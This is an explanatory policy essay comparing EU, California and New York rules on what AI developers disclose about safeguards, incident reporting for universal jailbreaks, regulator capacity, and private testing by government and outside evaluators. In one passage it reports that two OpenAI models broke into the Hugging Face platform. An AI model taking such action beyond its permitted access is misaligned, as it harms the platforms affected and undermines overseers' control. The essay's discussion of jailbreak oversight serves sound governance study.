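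The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies that sign its safety chapter must disclose. They publish summaries and give the full documents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. For each advanced model, the full documents describe every safeguard and its limitations, list the topics the model should refuse, and include the system prompt. The office can also request a detailed description of how each safeguard works. Companies may redact the full model report only where national security law requires it.

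California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main publication duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

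The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this wording. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same, but the framework must describe its measures "in detail" |
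| What it may leave out | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details it must hide for cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons | Same as California |
| Must it explain omissions? | The code doesn't require it | Yes, as far as it safely can | Yes, as far as it safely can |
| Who has the full version | The AI Office | The company, which must keep it for five years | The company, which must keep it for five years |
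| In force in December 2026? | Yes, for signatories | Yes | No |

None of the three requires a company to publish a classifier's weights or thresholds, or a jailbreak it hasn't fixed. A company could meet the EU code with a general description at level 3, and the state laws with even less. The developer still decides whether to publish a paper on the method.

The laws differ mainly in who can check what companies leave out. California requires a company to explain publicly what kind of information it removed and why, but doesn't require it to send the state the complete document. Anyone who suspects that the company removed too much can compare the explanation only with the published text. In the EU, a regulator can read the full version, but the public may not learn that anything is missing. New York could have both checks, because its law allows a new state office to require companies to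 submit their frameworks.

The state laws also have a gap for cybersecurity. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A person who jailbreaks a model and directs it through an attack step by step appears to fall outside that definition. Neither law would clearly require a list like the one for Fable 5, beyond the general restrictions on use. The EU code does cover models that help people carry out large cyberattacks.

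A universal jailbreak isn't automatically a reportable incident. California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours, but in most cases only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. If UK AISI found a universal jailbreak and nobody misused it, the developer would not have to tell either state. Under the EU code, the developer would have to reassess its framework if the jailbreak made its safeguards materially less effective. If the jailbreak undermined the developer's case that the risks were acceptable, it would also have to update its model report and send the update to the AI Office, though the public might not learn of the jailbreak.

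The federal government may also challenge the state laws. On December 11, 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Can the regulator use what it receives?

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

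But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. A team that size can't study every developer's safeguards as closely as UK AISI studied GPT-5.6's.

Companies may also disclose an incident publicly before they tell the regulator. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so this isn't a fair test of them. Still, a regulator can make little use of its right to see documents if it doesn't know what to ask for.

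### Showing a safeguard to a limited circle

The AI Office sees details about safeguards that the public doesn't. Developers also show their safeguards to government testers, people hired to break them, and other developers. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards so that the agencies could test both before release. It also offered staff to work alongside the agencies. Developers share some information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum.

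Sharing a safeguard's design privately lets capable people attack the safeguard with full knowledge of it, while most attackers lack that knowledge. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, for example, it reported universal jailbreaks to OpenAI without giving the public anything to copy.

The EU code makes some of this access standard practice. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate an advanced model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing the two versions would let an evaluator measure how much the safeguards reduce the help a user gets.

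A small group of insiders can find as many flaws as a large group of outsiders. As an invented example, suppose each of 36 insiders has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw, because they see the whole design, while each of 500 outsiders with a published summary has a 1% chance. If everyone works independently, the insiders find the flaw 98% of the time (1 − 0.9^36) and the outsiders 99% of the time (1 − 0.99^500). Independence is the weakest assumption here, because insiders who all trained in the same methods may all miss the same flaw, and their combined chance could then be much closer to 10%.

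One objection to limited circles is capture, in which testers become too close to the company they are checking. A tester who publishes harsh results may worry about losing access to the next model. Anthropic has also promised government testers a large allocation of computing power, which they may need but which makes them more dependent on the company. The EU code addresses part of the problem by barring signatories from retaliating against outside evaluators who follow its rules after a model's release. A company can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is less than half the time Project Zero currently gives software vendors. The delay can be longer if publication would materially increase the risk, and a company could argue that this covers almost any working jailbreak.

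A second objection is that the public can't check the conclusions of those who see test results in private. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and a US official gave different impressions of what CAISI had concluded, and readers without the results had to decide whom to believe. Outsiders also can't judge a government's decision to act, or not act, on results it receives in private.

Limited circles also leave out independent researchers. The EU code requires evaluators who test a model before release to have experience in the relevant field and in testing models, and to have secure ways to handle information. These requirements are sensible for someone who will see how a bioweapons classifier works, but they favour established organizations over a student with an unusual idea. Hall and colleagues count broad outside scrutiny, which they call "many eyes", among the practices that made computer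 security better at finding and repairing flaws. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

Hall and colleagues treat openness as a way of deciding what to tell whom, not as publishing everything, which leaves room for private testing. The EU code requires signatories to publish their criteria for selecting the evaluators who get access after release. A researcher who wasn't invited can at least apply and, if the company turns them down, see which requirement they failed to meet.
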